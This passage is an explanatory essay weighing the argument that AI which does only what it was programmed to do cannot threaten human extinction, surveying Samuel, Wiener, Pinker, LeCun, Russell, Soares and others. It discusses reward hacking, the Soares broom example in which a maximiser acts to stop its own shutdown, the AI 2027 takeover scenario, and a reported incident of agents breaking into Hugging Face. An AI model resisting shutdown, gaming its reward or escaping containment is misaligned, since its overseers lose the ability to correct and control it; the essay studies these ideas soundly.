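# Whether AI that performs only programmed functions can threaten human extinction

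## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that carries out tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing computer code or planning a journey, for which people otherwise rely on their own intelligence. Some researchers warn that advanced forms of it could lead to human extinction. A common reply is that this cannot happen, because a computer only performs the functions that people gave it. In steps, the reply runs like this:

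1. AI does only what people programmed it to do.
2. So AI has no autonomous or creative thought.
3. Nothing without autonomous or creative thought can threaten humanity with extinction.
4. So AI cannot threaten humanity with extinction.

Anyone who accepts 2 and 3 has to accept 4. But the step from 1 to 2 needs a further premise, that whatever does only what people programmed it to do cannot think autonomously or creatively. People who give the argument rarely state this premise. Unstated premises are common in the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about the risks and effects of AI, and found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of 1,943 conclusions. Whether the unstated premise in this argument is true depends on what "programmed" means.

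### Three senses of "programmed"

Calling a machine "programmed" can mean that it runs on instructions, that it behaves in ways people specified in advance, or that it has only the goals people supplied. A thermostat, a chess program and a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) show that a machine can be programmed in one of these senses but not another.

An ordinary thermostat turns the heater on below a set temperature and off above it. People chose both the rule and the temperature, so the thermostat counts as programmed whichever sense of the word one uses.

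The programmers of a traditional, hand-written chess program specify the rules of chess, the aim of winning, a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves, and a formula for scoring the resulting positions. The program uses these to calculate its moves. In a position no one has seen before, it plays a move that its programmers did not choose and, if they are weaker players than the program, might never have found.

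A language model also runs on instructions, which are long sequences of arithmetic on billions of numbers. Informed people disagree about whether humans specified its behaviour and whether they supplied its goals.

| | Runs on instructions | Behaves as people specified in advance | Has only goals that people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | The method, yes; the moves, no | Yes |
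| Language model | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Premise 1 is trivially true if "programmed" means running on instructions. Everything a computer does is programmed in that sense, including anything alarming it might one day do, so the premise rules nothing out and gives step 2 no support. Premise 1 would give step 2 some support in either of the other senses, but then it needs evidence. It would be a mistake to defend the premise in the first sense and then draw a conclusion that depends on one of the others.

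### How a trained model differs from a hand-written program

A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand writes rules, such as moving any message whose subject line contains certain words. The programmer changes what the filter does by changing a rule, and finds out why a message went missing by reading the rules.

A model, the trained network at the core of a modern AI system, has no such list. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Together the weights determine the output for each input. Programmers write the code that runs the network and adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the weights one by one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, such models learn tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions.

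A language model is first trained to predict text. The training program takes a passage from an enormous collection, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No one enters a definition of a verb or the location of Paris. Whatever helps the model predict text tends to end up in the weights, in a form that people find very hard to read.

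After this stage, the model is good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant. Developers then train it further, partly on chosen examples and partly by reward, which is a score given to each answer the model produces. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of people who compared answers. For mathematics or computer code, it can come from an automatic check on whether the answer is correct.

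*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat trained by the same method. The thermostat starts with no rule and switches the heater on and off at random. It earns more reward when it switches the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, and over many trials it settles into doing that. It may end up with exactly the rule an engineer would have written, but it learned that rule by trial and error, using a score that people supplied. Anyone can check whether a single rule about temperature is the one they wanted. No one can check billions of weights that way, and a model sometimes gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

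This is the basis for doubting premise 1 in its second sense. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that a video-game character speaks a line because a person put it there. When a language model summarises a financial document, its developers cannot say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

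The comparison with growing can mislead too, because developers choose the data, the scoring and the design of the network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging practice of publishing "specifications" or "constitutions" that set out how a model ought to behave. Such a document is a specification in the everyday sense, but it differs from a program because writing a sentence in it does not by itself make the model comply. Training has to do that, and may only partly succeed. Koçak and colleagues found that the extinction debate as a whole divides at roughly this point, between those who regard AI as an artefact its makers can anticipate and control and those who regard it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers foresee.

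Many people outside the field think AI follows hand-written rules. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 33% answered that programmers wrote down rules. Asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 28% picked the accurate answer, that it guesses which words should come next. The poll did not cover extinction, but its results suggest that some people who assert premise 1 mean it literally, as a claim about rules that somebody wrote.

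The third sense, about goals, is harder to pin down. A developer supplies a reward and a user supplies a task, but the trained model does not necessarily pursue either. It might pursue something else (a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users wanted is usually called misalignment), or it might have nothing stable enough to call a goal. Casper and colleagues write that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. This lack of understanding supports neither the claim that models have goals of their own nor the assurance that they have only the goals people give them.

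### From model to agent

A language model by itself turns text into more text and then stops. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes many steps towards a task without a person choosing each one. The software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, gives it the task and a list of actions, such as searching the web, running a program or making a purchase. The model's output names one action, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit.

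AI systems differ greatly in how much people specify in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels, with people specifying less at each step up. At the first level, a program displays the model's output. At the second, the output determines which of two prewritten paths the program takes. At the third, it determines which tool the program uses and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also determines whether the program continues and what it does next, though people still decide which functions exist. At the fifth, the model writes new code and runs it.

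"Autonomous" is a second ambiguous word in the argument. Mitchell and colleagues use it in their scale to mean how much control a person has handed over. They distinguish this from the philosophical idea of an agent that acts on its own beliefs and desires, and they doubt that AI agents have agency in this second sense. Premise 2 may therefore be right about autonomous *thought* without ruling out autonomous *operation*. Anyone defending premise 3 would then have to specify which of the two an extinction-level threat requires.

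A similar distinction applies to goals and consciousness. To be conscious is to have experiences, so that there is something it feels like to be that creature. To be goal-directed is to choose actions for their effect on some outcome and to adjust when obstacles appear, with or without feelings. Researchers can test for the second by watching behaviour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as a fraction:

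$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose that choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 15 cm, and that the model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm but builds a tower of 16 cm. It scores one half, because it gained 1 cm over random choice when it could have gained 2 cm. Models from early 2025 often fell short of a full score because they took fewer measurements than when measuring was their only task. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The definition, which does not refer to consciousness, is still useful because it separates a system's ability from how fully the system applies that ability to a goal.

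Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a different test, by which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe fails, since it would sit there even if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because if the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat passes when it is considered together with the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reward, since the training process adapts but the finished product, with its weights fixed, generally does not. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This helps a defender of premise 1 more when that process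 is an engineer with a purpose than when it is automatic training on a score. Agents built on language models are harder still for the defender, because they receive the result of each action before the next one and can change course with their weights fixed.

### What "extinction" covers, and when

Extinction means that no human being is left alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish it from two outcomes that are often grouped with it. One is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, although people survive. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over its own future, possibly while living in comfort. A disaster that killed half the people on Earth would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it would not be extinction, because about four billion people would still be alive.

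Sienicki and Sienicki think extinction needs its own argument, because people live in so many places and circumstances that some might well adapt to almost anything. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Showing that AI could wreck financial markets or start a regional war is not enough. Likewise, a successful defense of conclusion 4 shows only that AI cannot kill everybody; AI might still kill a great many people. The conclusion also needs a definition of "threaten", which may or may not include misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause.

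"AI cannot threaten extinction" may be a claim about existing systems or about any AI of this kind that anyone could ever build. For existing systems, the closest thing to an official assessment concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Casper and colleagues repeated the judgement in July 2026, citing that report, and added that evidence of the underlying capabilities was growing. However, the assessment rests on evidence published before December 2025, and the report itself cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, or grows more than threefold a year. Even a firm conclusion about loss of control would not settle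 whether AI can threaten extinction, because the two are different outcomes.

Many people who see no danger today base their view on timing. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written to rebut such views, reports a frequent objection that superintelligent machines are hundreds or even thousands of years away, so working on their dangers now would waste effort. Someone can hold this view and fully accept that such machines would be dangerous. The argument from programming makes a much bolder claim, with no time limit. If premise 1 holds because of what computers are, it holds for every computer anyone will ever build, so the weakness of existing systems does not support the argument.

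Experts disagree mostly about what comes later. When Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 19% concerned present facts. The arguments came from podcast guests, who are hardly a representative sample, and language models did most of the sorting. For example, two computer scientists in the study, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They differ over how gradually new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

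People take three positions on the argument. Its defenders hold that a machine without a will of its own cannot threaten humanity. Their opponents answer that a machine could do so if it were capable enough and pursued some goal, whether or not it had anything like a human mind. A third group thinks the danger comes from the people who use machines and from what they connect the machines to. The disagreement depends on four questions: whether today's systems do only what people specified, whether they produce anything new, whether pursuing an assigned goal leads a machine to seek power, and what killing everyone would require.

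## The view that a machine without a will cannot threaten humanity

People defend the argument from programming in four ways. Some deny that a machine can have a will. Others claim that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that language models do not gain dangerous abilities on their own, or that people are behind everything a machine does. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Each supports a different part of the argument and needs a different additional premise to rule out an extinction-level threat.

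### A machine has no will

Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who taught a computer to play checkers in the 1950s and was soon losing to it, wrote one of the clearest statements of the no-will argument. He was responding to the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), whose *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* appeared in *Science* that May. Wiener rejected the common claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, an idea that goes back to Ada Lovelace in the 1840s. Samuel replied in the same journal that September that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer wrote. He then repeated the claim Wiener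 had rejected, with the words "Wiener to the contrary", which appear in the version of the passage in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*.

Samuel's own program illustrates what a subsidiary intention is. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), Samuel gave the machine a model of the board and instructions for looking ahead through moves and replies. A game offers about $10^{40}$ choices, far too many to check, so he added two routines for learning from experience. One stored past positions and their outcomes, and the other improved how the machine appraised new positions. Nobody programmed the machine to trap a particular piece. An opponent might still say that the machine meant to trap it, and Samuel could agree, because that aim followed from the aim of winning through routines he had supplied. Samuel did not change his mind after losing to the machine. He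 said it won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it finish in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

Samuel accepted that machines would outplay people. He expected programs that modified their own rules, programmed other machines and designed more powerful ones. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how, and that showing it how takes more understanding than the machine ends up with. In his view, people would therefore remain dominant. The case against extinction depends mostly on this last step, since a machine with no will could still do enormous damage if nobody understood it well enough to stop it.

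Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception. Researchers were already building small machines whose connections grew stronger automatically after successful responses. The best known, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, learned to recognise letters and numbers. Samuel granted that someone might, in theory, one day build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. But he thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely to be built as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, although the figures in the article (10 billion cells, about 100 connections each, 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection) come to roughly $10 billion.

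Today's models look more like Samuel's exception than like his checkers program. They are networks whose connections an automatic process adjusts, though they are not copies of a brain, so his odds do not strictly apply to them. Samuel also said that people's control over such a machine would grow only as fast as their understanding of it. Developers built language models without that understanding and still cannot read most of what the weights contain. By Samuel's own reasoning, his reassurance is weaker for a language model than for a program whose every rule he had written.

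Samuel continued to hold that machines do not threaten humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) returned to an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, from 1952. Wiener had written that machines do not threaten us with an independent will, only with "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", because computers were far simpler than brains. Samuel pointed out that the gap had narrowed a great deal and that chips with a million circuit elements were on the way, but he judged the conclusion "still valid". Without Wiener's reason, the conclusion rested only on Samuel's own argument that a machine has no intentions except those that come from its programmer.

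This supports premise 1 of the argument from programming (AI does only what people programmed it to do) in the sense that people specified the behaviour and supplied the goals. Samuel also defended the step to premise 2, that AI has no autonomous thought. He wrote that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Some of his colleagues readily accepted the second option. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other pioneers of the field, told Burck's readers that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes do the first programming and experience does the rest.

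Samuel's argument is incomplete however that dispute is settled. To get from "no will" to "no extinction threat", he would need to show that every subsidiary intention a machine derives from a harmless instruction is also harmless, or that people can always intervene in time. This is easy to show for checkers, where the machine can derive only moves on a board. Samuel also made an exception for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", which matters far more in anything connected to weapons than in a board game.

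### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, base their arguments on motives instead of programs. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) traces his public scepticism to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and having that ability does not give anyone a particular goal. Human reasoning comes with urges to beat rivals and pile up resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. An engineer who builds an intelligent machine does not need to include those urges.

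LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in *Scientific American* in 2019. They argued that artificial intelligence never had to survive natural selection, so it never acquired the survival instinct from which a drive to dominate might grow. LeCun had also been saying this publicly while he worked at Facebook. The reading list in the survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy includes an article headlined *AI Won't Seek to Dominate Humanity Says Facebook's Head of AI*. In November 2026, Pinker appeared on Shermer's podcast, and Shermer (2026) opened the episode description, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

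This argument is stronger than it may first appear because it does not depend on premise 2. If Pinker and LeCun are right, even a machine that thought autonomously and creatively would have no reason to conquer anyone, just as a brilliant mathematician may have no wish to run a country. The argument supports premise 1 in its third sense, that a machine has only the goals people supply, but a defender could lose the debates about creativity and unpredictability and still hold this argument. It also refutes the assumption, common in films, that a clever enough machine must come to resent its makers.

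How widely this argument applies depends on where drives can come from. Evolution gave humans theirs, but other processes might also produce them. Training also keeps changes that raise a score, and a language model learns from the writing of ambitious people. Pinker's contrast between evolved and designed minds fits a thermostat better than a trained model, whose designers choose the data and the score but not the result. Training may never produce anything like a drive, but showing that would require evidence about trained models rather than about primate history.

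A machine might also kill people without any wish to dominate them. Pinker opens his November essay with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote with others. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons and drones. It need not hate people or enjoy power to do this, because it kills them for being in the way of its construction. Pinker is plainly incredulous, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the imaginary machine that makes paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. He may well be right, but the lack of an evolved urge to dominate would not be the reason, since neither machine needs one. To rule out these scenarios, Pinker has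 to argue either that a machine would not pursue its task in this way or that it could not succeed.

*Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026) reports that LeCun also considers current AI not smart enough to control humanity. He expects AI to advance gradually in many separate fields, without the sudden appearance of a system with superhuman powers, and he thinks that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, likewise denies that anyone knows how to build a machine too capable for people to control. If they are right, their arguments go much of the way toward showing that AI cannot threaten humanity. But these are forecasts about capability and engineering, and they would be just as reassuring if machines had wills.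 They may also become outdated, because later systems may be smart enough to control humanity even if those of 2026 are not.

### Abilities that depend on instructions

Samuel, Pinker and LeCun reason about machines in general, while researchers at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt ran experiments on language models to investigate the question. The University of Bath (2024) announced that such models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat to humanity.

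The experiments examined what researchers call emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear as models grow, although nobody trained the models for them. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, the co-author at Bath, explained that people worry that if bigger models keep solving problems no one predicted they could, a future model might acquire hazardous abilities, including reasoning and planning, without anyone intending it.

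The team had a less alarming explanation, in-context learning, in which a model completes a task by following a few examples in its input. Suppose a user types three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth with no label. The model will usually supply the label by continuing the user's pattern. Its weights do not change, and it keeps nothing from the examples once they are gone.

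The Bath and Darmstadt team ran thousands of experiments testing language models on tasks the models had not seen before. For example, language models can answer questions about social situations, though no one trained them specifically for that. Earlier researchers took this to mean that the models "know" about social life. The team concluded instead that the models were following instructions, which it treats as a use of in-context learning. It also concluded that this ability, together with memory and skill with language, explains both what the models can do and where they fail.

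In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a post on a University of Bath blog, Tayyar Madabushi connects the finding about examples in a prompt to human survival. Tayyar Madabushi argues that completing a task from examples requires clear and explicit instructions for anything beyond the most obvious tasks. On this view, a system that needs such instructions is not acting autonomously, so it will not do something unexpected, innovative and dangerous without being told how. The university therefore describes language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

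Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to giving premise 1 the evidence it needs, and it also bears on creativity. But each of the three adjectives goes beyond what the experiments show. Someone with terrible aims could direct a "controllable" model, and the university's own announcement acknowledges that people can misuse the technology. "Predictable" is hard to reconcile with Tayyar Madabushi's account of hallucination, in which a model follows an instruction fluently but produces something false. He also warns users that models are likely to make errors on complex tasks unless the instructions are explicit enough. Such a system does what someone asked only in a loose sense. "Safe" would follow if instructions determined everything a model did, but an agent may take hundreds of steps after a single one-sentence instruction.

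Iryna Gurevych, who led the research at Darmstadt, described the result more cautiously in the same announcement. She said the findings "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Rather, they show that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking skills associated with particular threats, and that people can control how language models learn "very well after all". Her claim about thinking skills concerns the evidence for only one possible source of danger, in the models that the team tested. It is much easier to defend than the headline, and it does not rule out danger from other sources or from later models.

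Later models have made part of this case outdated. The university predicted that larger models would write more sophisticated language and follow detailed prompts better but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Two years later, AI systems are solving research problems in mathematics. Even LeCun, who said in Seoul that today's AI mostly replays knowledge humanity has already built up, made an exception for mathematics and software development. The experimental findings may still hold for the models of that time, but anyone who relies on them now has to show that newer systems also have no abilities beyond what in-context learning explains, and that no one will instruct such a system to do something catastrophic. Tayyar Madabushi limits his claim to language models. He allows that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential risk, though he sees no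 indication that this is likely or even possible.

### People behind everything a machine does

Other writers object to the idea that machines act by themselves. Dominik Schlienger, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of the Arts Helsinki, argues in the university's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* that a computer is an extension of human thought and is to the brain "what the hammer is to the hand". People write all software, usually in large communities of programmers, designers and users, and code is a kind of language, which has meaning only through the people who use it. Schlienger thinks that people who expect a computer to think independently have confused a sign with what it stands for, as if the code itself contained the meaning. In his view, the harms of AI come directly from sloppy human thinking, and blaming the machine lets people escape their collective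 responsibility and also suits whoever controls the machine.

The claim that software performs only programmed functions is literally true of only part of a modern AI system, because nobody wrote a trained model's weights line by line. Schlienger has a reasonable reply, which is that people wrote most of the text the weights came from and chose the scores that shaped them. But his argument concerns meaning, and physical effects do not depend on meaning. If a program's output opens a valve at a chemical plant, the valve opens whether or not the program understood anything. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can also keep working for hours after its user has left. Schlienger gives good support to premise 2, about autonomous thought. His conclusion also requires premise 3, that nothing without such thought can threaten humanity, and a theory of meaning does not establish that.

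The same idea reached a much larger audience in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, added that he put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, replied that people should worry about the humans and not the machines. Hiltzik (2026) wrote in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* that everything anyone attributes to an AI system "boils down at some level to human activity".

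Hiltzik applies this to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He writes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards. LeCun similarly told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the enclosures meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. Hiltzik also quotes Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who blames misleading metaphors for much of the alarm. She argues that when people describe software as "rogue agents" that scheme and escape from cages, they lose sight of the engineers who failed to make the tests safe. On extinction itself, Hiltzik relies on researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, who thought that an actor would have to overcome significant constraints to cause it.

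Hiltzik treats AI's successes in the same way. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician who had been working on the problem accused the company of taking over unpublished work, which OpenAI denied. Hiltzik regards the dispute as further evidence that AI does nothing entirely by itself. It may be, but the dispute is about who deserves credit, and its outcome doesn't affect whether a system can turn human ideas into a proof.

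Hiltzik's column shifts between two meanings of control. He writes that the bots are "still under their handlers' control" and, in the same sentence, that the handlers have "taken their eyes off the ball". People could have prevented the break-in and remain responsible for it, but that doesn't mean anyone was steering the agents while it happened. Similarly, people design, build and fail to maintain dams, so a dam failure results from human activity at every level, but no one controls the water once the wall gives way. Hiltzik's point helps to decide whom to blame and where to look for a remedy. To conclude that there is "no extinction threat", he would have to show that people will in fact keep watch, or that a lapse could never do great harm. He cites researchers who say that people can control AI systems if they bother to, but the claim that people will bother still needs support.

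The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the idea of extinction on everyone else. For years, he writes, its leaders have cultivated a myth in which brilliant men create technology that ordinary people cannot understand. The danger flatters them because, in the myth, it comes from their genius. Journalists then assume that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said on television that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the interviewer could only express astonishment.

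Ball gives people a reason to discount testimony about extinction, but he does not directly support any premise of the argument from programming. The reason matters because an estimate such as 10% rests on little besides the judgement of the person who offers it. But a self-serving prediction can still come true, so discounting the testimony gives no evidence either way about extinction. The self-serving motive is also open to dispute. As Ball notes, Hinton left Google to speak more freely. And LeCun, who agrees with Ball that the fear is groundless, thinks that executives who say AI could kill us all are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

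Very few of these writers think AI is harmless. Tayyar Madabushi says no one can overstate the danger of cheap, fluent fake news to democracies. Hiltzik lists lost jobs and the environmental damage from data centres. Pinker's open letter appeared under a subtitle saying that the dangers of AI are real. The technology writer Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, denies that AI will exterminate the human race but thinks what large technology companies are doing with it is bad enough. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. These concessions make the view more believable, but a machine can help one group of people kill another without having a will. Its lack of a will therefore can't explain why such killing would always stop short of everyone.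 If it would, the reason has to lie in the weapons, the defences or the people involved.

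## The view that capability and the pursuit of a goal are enough

The opposing case is older than Samuel's defense. In his 1960 article, Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which makes them effective and may make them dangerous. He was responding to an opinion he attributed to "the man in the street", that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. He noticed that people often take this to mean also that a machine must always remain under human control, so that someone can step in at any moment and change what it does. That is nearly the argument from programming, and Wiener thought the public should reject all of it.

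### Learning, speed and literal obedience

Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers machine, which ran Samuel's program. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops from time to time to calculate which weights would have best matched the wins in its past games, then plays on with those weights. According to Wiener, ten to twenty hours of this were enough for the checkers machine to beat the person who had programmed it. He admitted that the list of features was fixed and that the machine was clumsy in the endgame, where it kept using a strategy suited to a full board. People had supplied the features and the method of adjusting the weights, but the machine calculated the final weights, and the tactics that beat the programmer came from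 those weights.

He also conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the understanding may come years after the machine has finished its task, too late for criticism to help. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Someone with a working off switch may likewise not find out in time that they need to use it. Samuel's reply, that a machine's intentions all come from its programmer, does not solve this problem, because a machine can act faster than its operator can understand it, no matter who supplied the intentions.

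Speed matters most when the machine is doing the wrong thing, and Wiener expected that to happen often, because machines pursue the goal people state rather than the one they intend. Suppose someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's other example was a machine that decides when to launch weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. War games need a scoring system, and if the score does not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. The mistake is the same in both cases, and the second is much worse only because the machine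 controls weapons.

Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves, who must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, fits badly with the rest of the article. The slaves had wishes of their own, and Samuel denied that a machine could have any. Wiener makes the same point with the bottle factory example, without comparing machines to people.

Wiener had been much calmer in 1952. In the paper that Samuel later quoted, he denied that the danger of machines was that of an independent will, and he thought the age of the machine might be one of great prosperity and culture. Samuel regarded the change as the start of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". But the two papers differ less over the will than Samuel's remark suggests, since the bottle factory in the 1960 paper has no will either and only carries out its owner's stupid instructions.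 Wiener's estimate of what machines could do changed most. In 1952 he did not think machines would soon translate languages or turn speech into writing without human help, but by 1960 a machine had learned to beat its maker at checkers.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener later put the question in religious terms, using the Book of Job, in which the Devil plays a game against God for Job's soul. God made the Devil, and all the Devil's powers seem to come from God, so it is hard to see how God could lose. Wiener answered that God could lose if he were very strong but not all-powerful. The inventor of a learning machine is a creator of this limited kind.

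### A wrong objective, faithfully pursued

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, credits Wiener with spotting what is wrong with the usual way of building AI, in which people build a machine that optimises and then give it an objective. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this the "standard model" and writes that machines "have no objectives of their own". This is premise 1 of the argument from programming (AI does only what people programmed it to do) in its third sense, about goals, but Russell draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that the machine will pursue whatever objective it gets, mistakes included, and that if it is also more intelligent than people, it will succeed and people will lose.

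Russell's real-life example is the software that chooses what social media users see. Its objective is typically to get users to click. It can get more clicks by changing what people like than by just showing them what they already like, because users with predictable tastes are easier to serve, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Nobody has to program the software to make users more extreme. Russell blames such software for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That historical claim needs far more evidence than a plausible mechanism, but the mechanism is enough to show how an objective that looks harmless can reward something its designers never considered.

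Nate Soares works through a simpler case in *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a talk he gave at Google as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI safe. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Imagine that he wrote a program instead, which scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and that the broom always takes the action with the highest expected score. For any action $a$, that is simply the probability that the cauldron ends up full:

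$$\text{expected score}(a) = 1 \times P(\text{full} \mid a) + 0 \times P(\text{not full} \mid a) = P(\text{full} \mid a)$$

The broom keeps fetching water, even though extra water earns it nothing, because it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the probability that the cauldron is full stands at 99.9% and one more bucket would raise it to 99.95%, the broom fetches the bucket. Flooding the floor doesn't lower its score, because Mickey left the floor out of the score. Switching the broom off would lower the probability, so the same calculation favours any action that stops Mickey from doing so. Soares points out that the broom does all this by following its program too well, not by rebelling.

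The example assumes a machine that goes on maximising long after a sensible worker would have stopped. Soares thinks people can avoid this, but only by deliberate design. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they ask permission and let people switch them off. Both think the danger comes from combining intelligence with a fixed objective that is slightly wrong, rather than from intelligence itself. How well this describes a trained language model is an open question, since nobody writes an objective into one the way Mickey does.

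### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine clever enough to outwit humanity could still devote itself to filling cauldrons. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. Bostrom's examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

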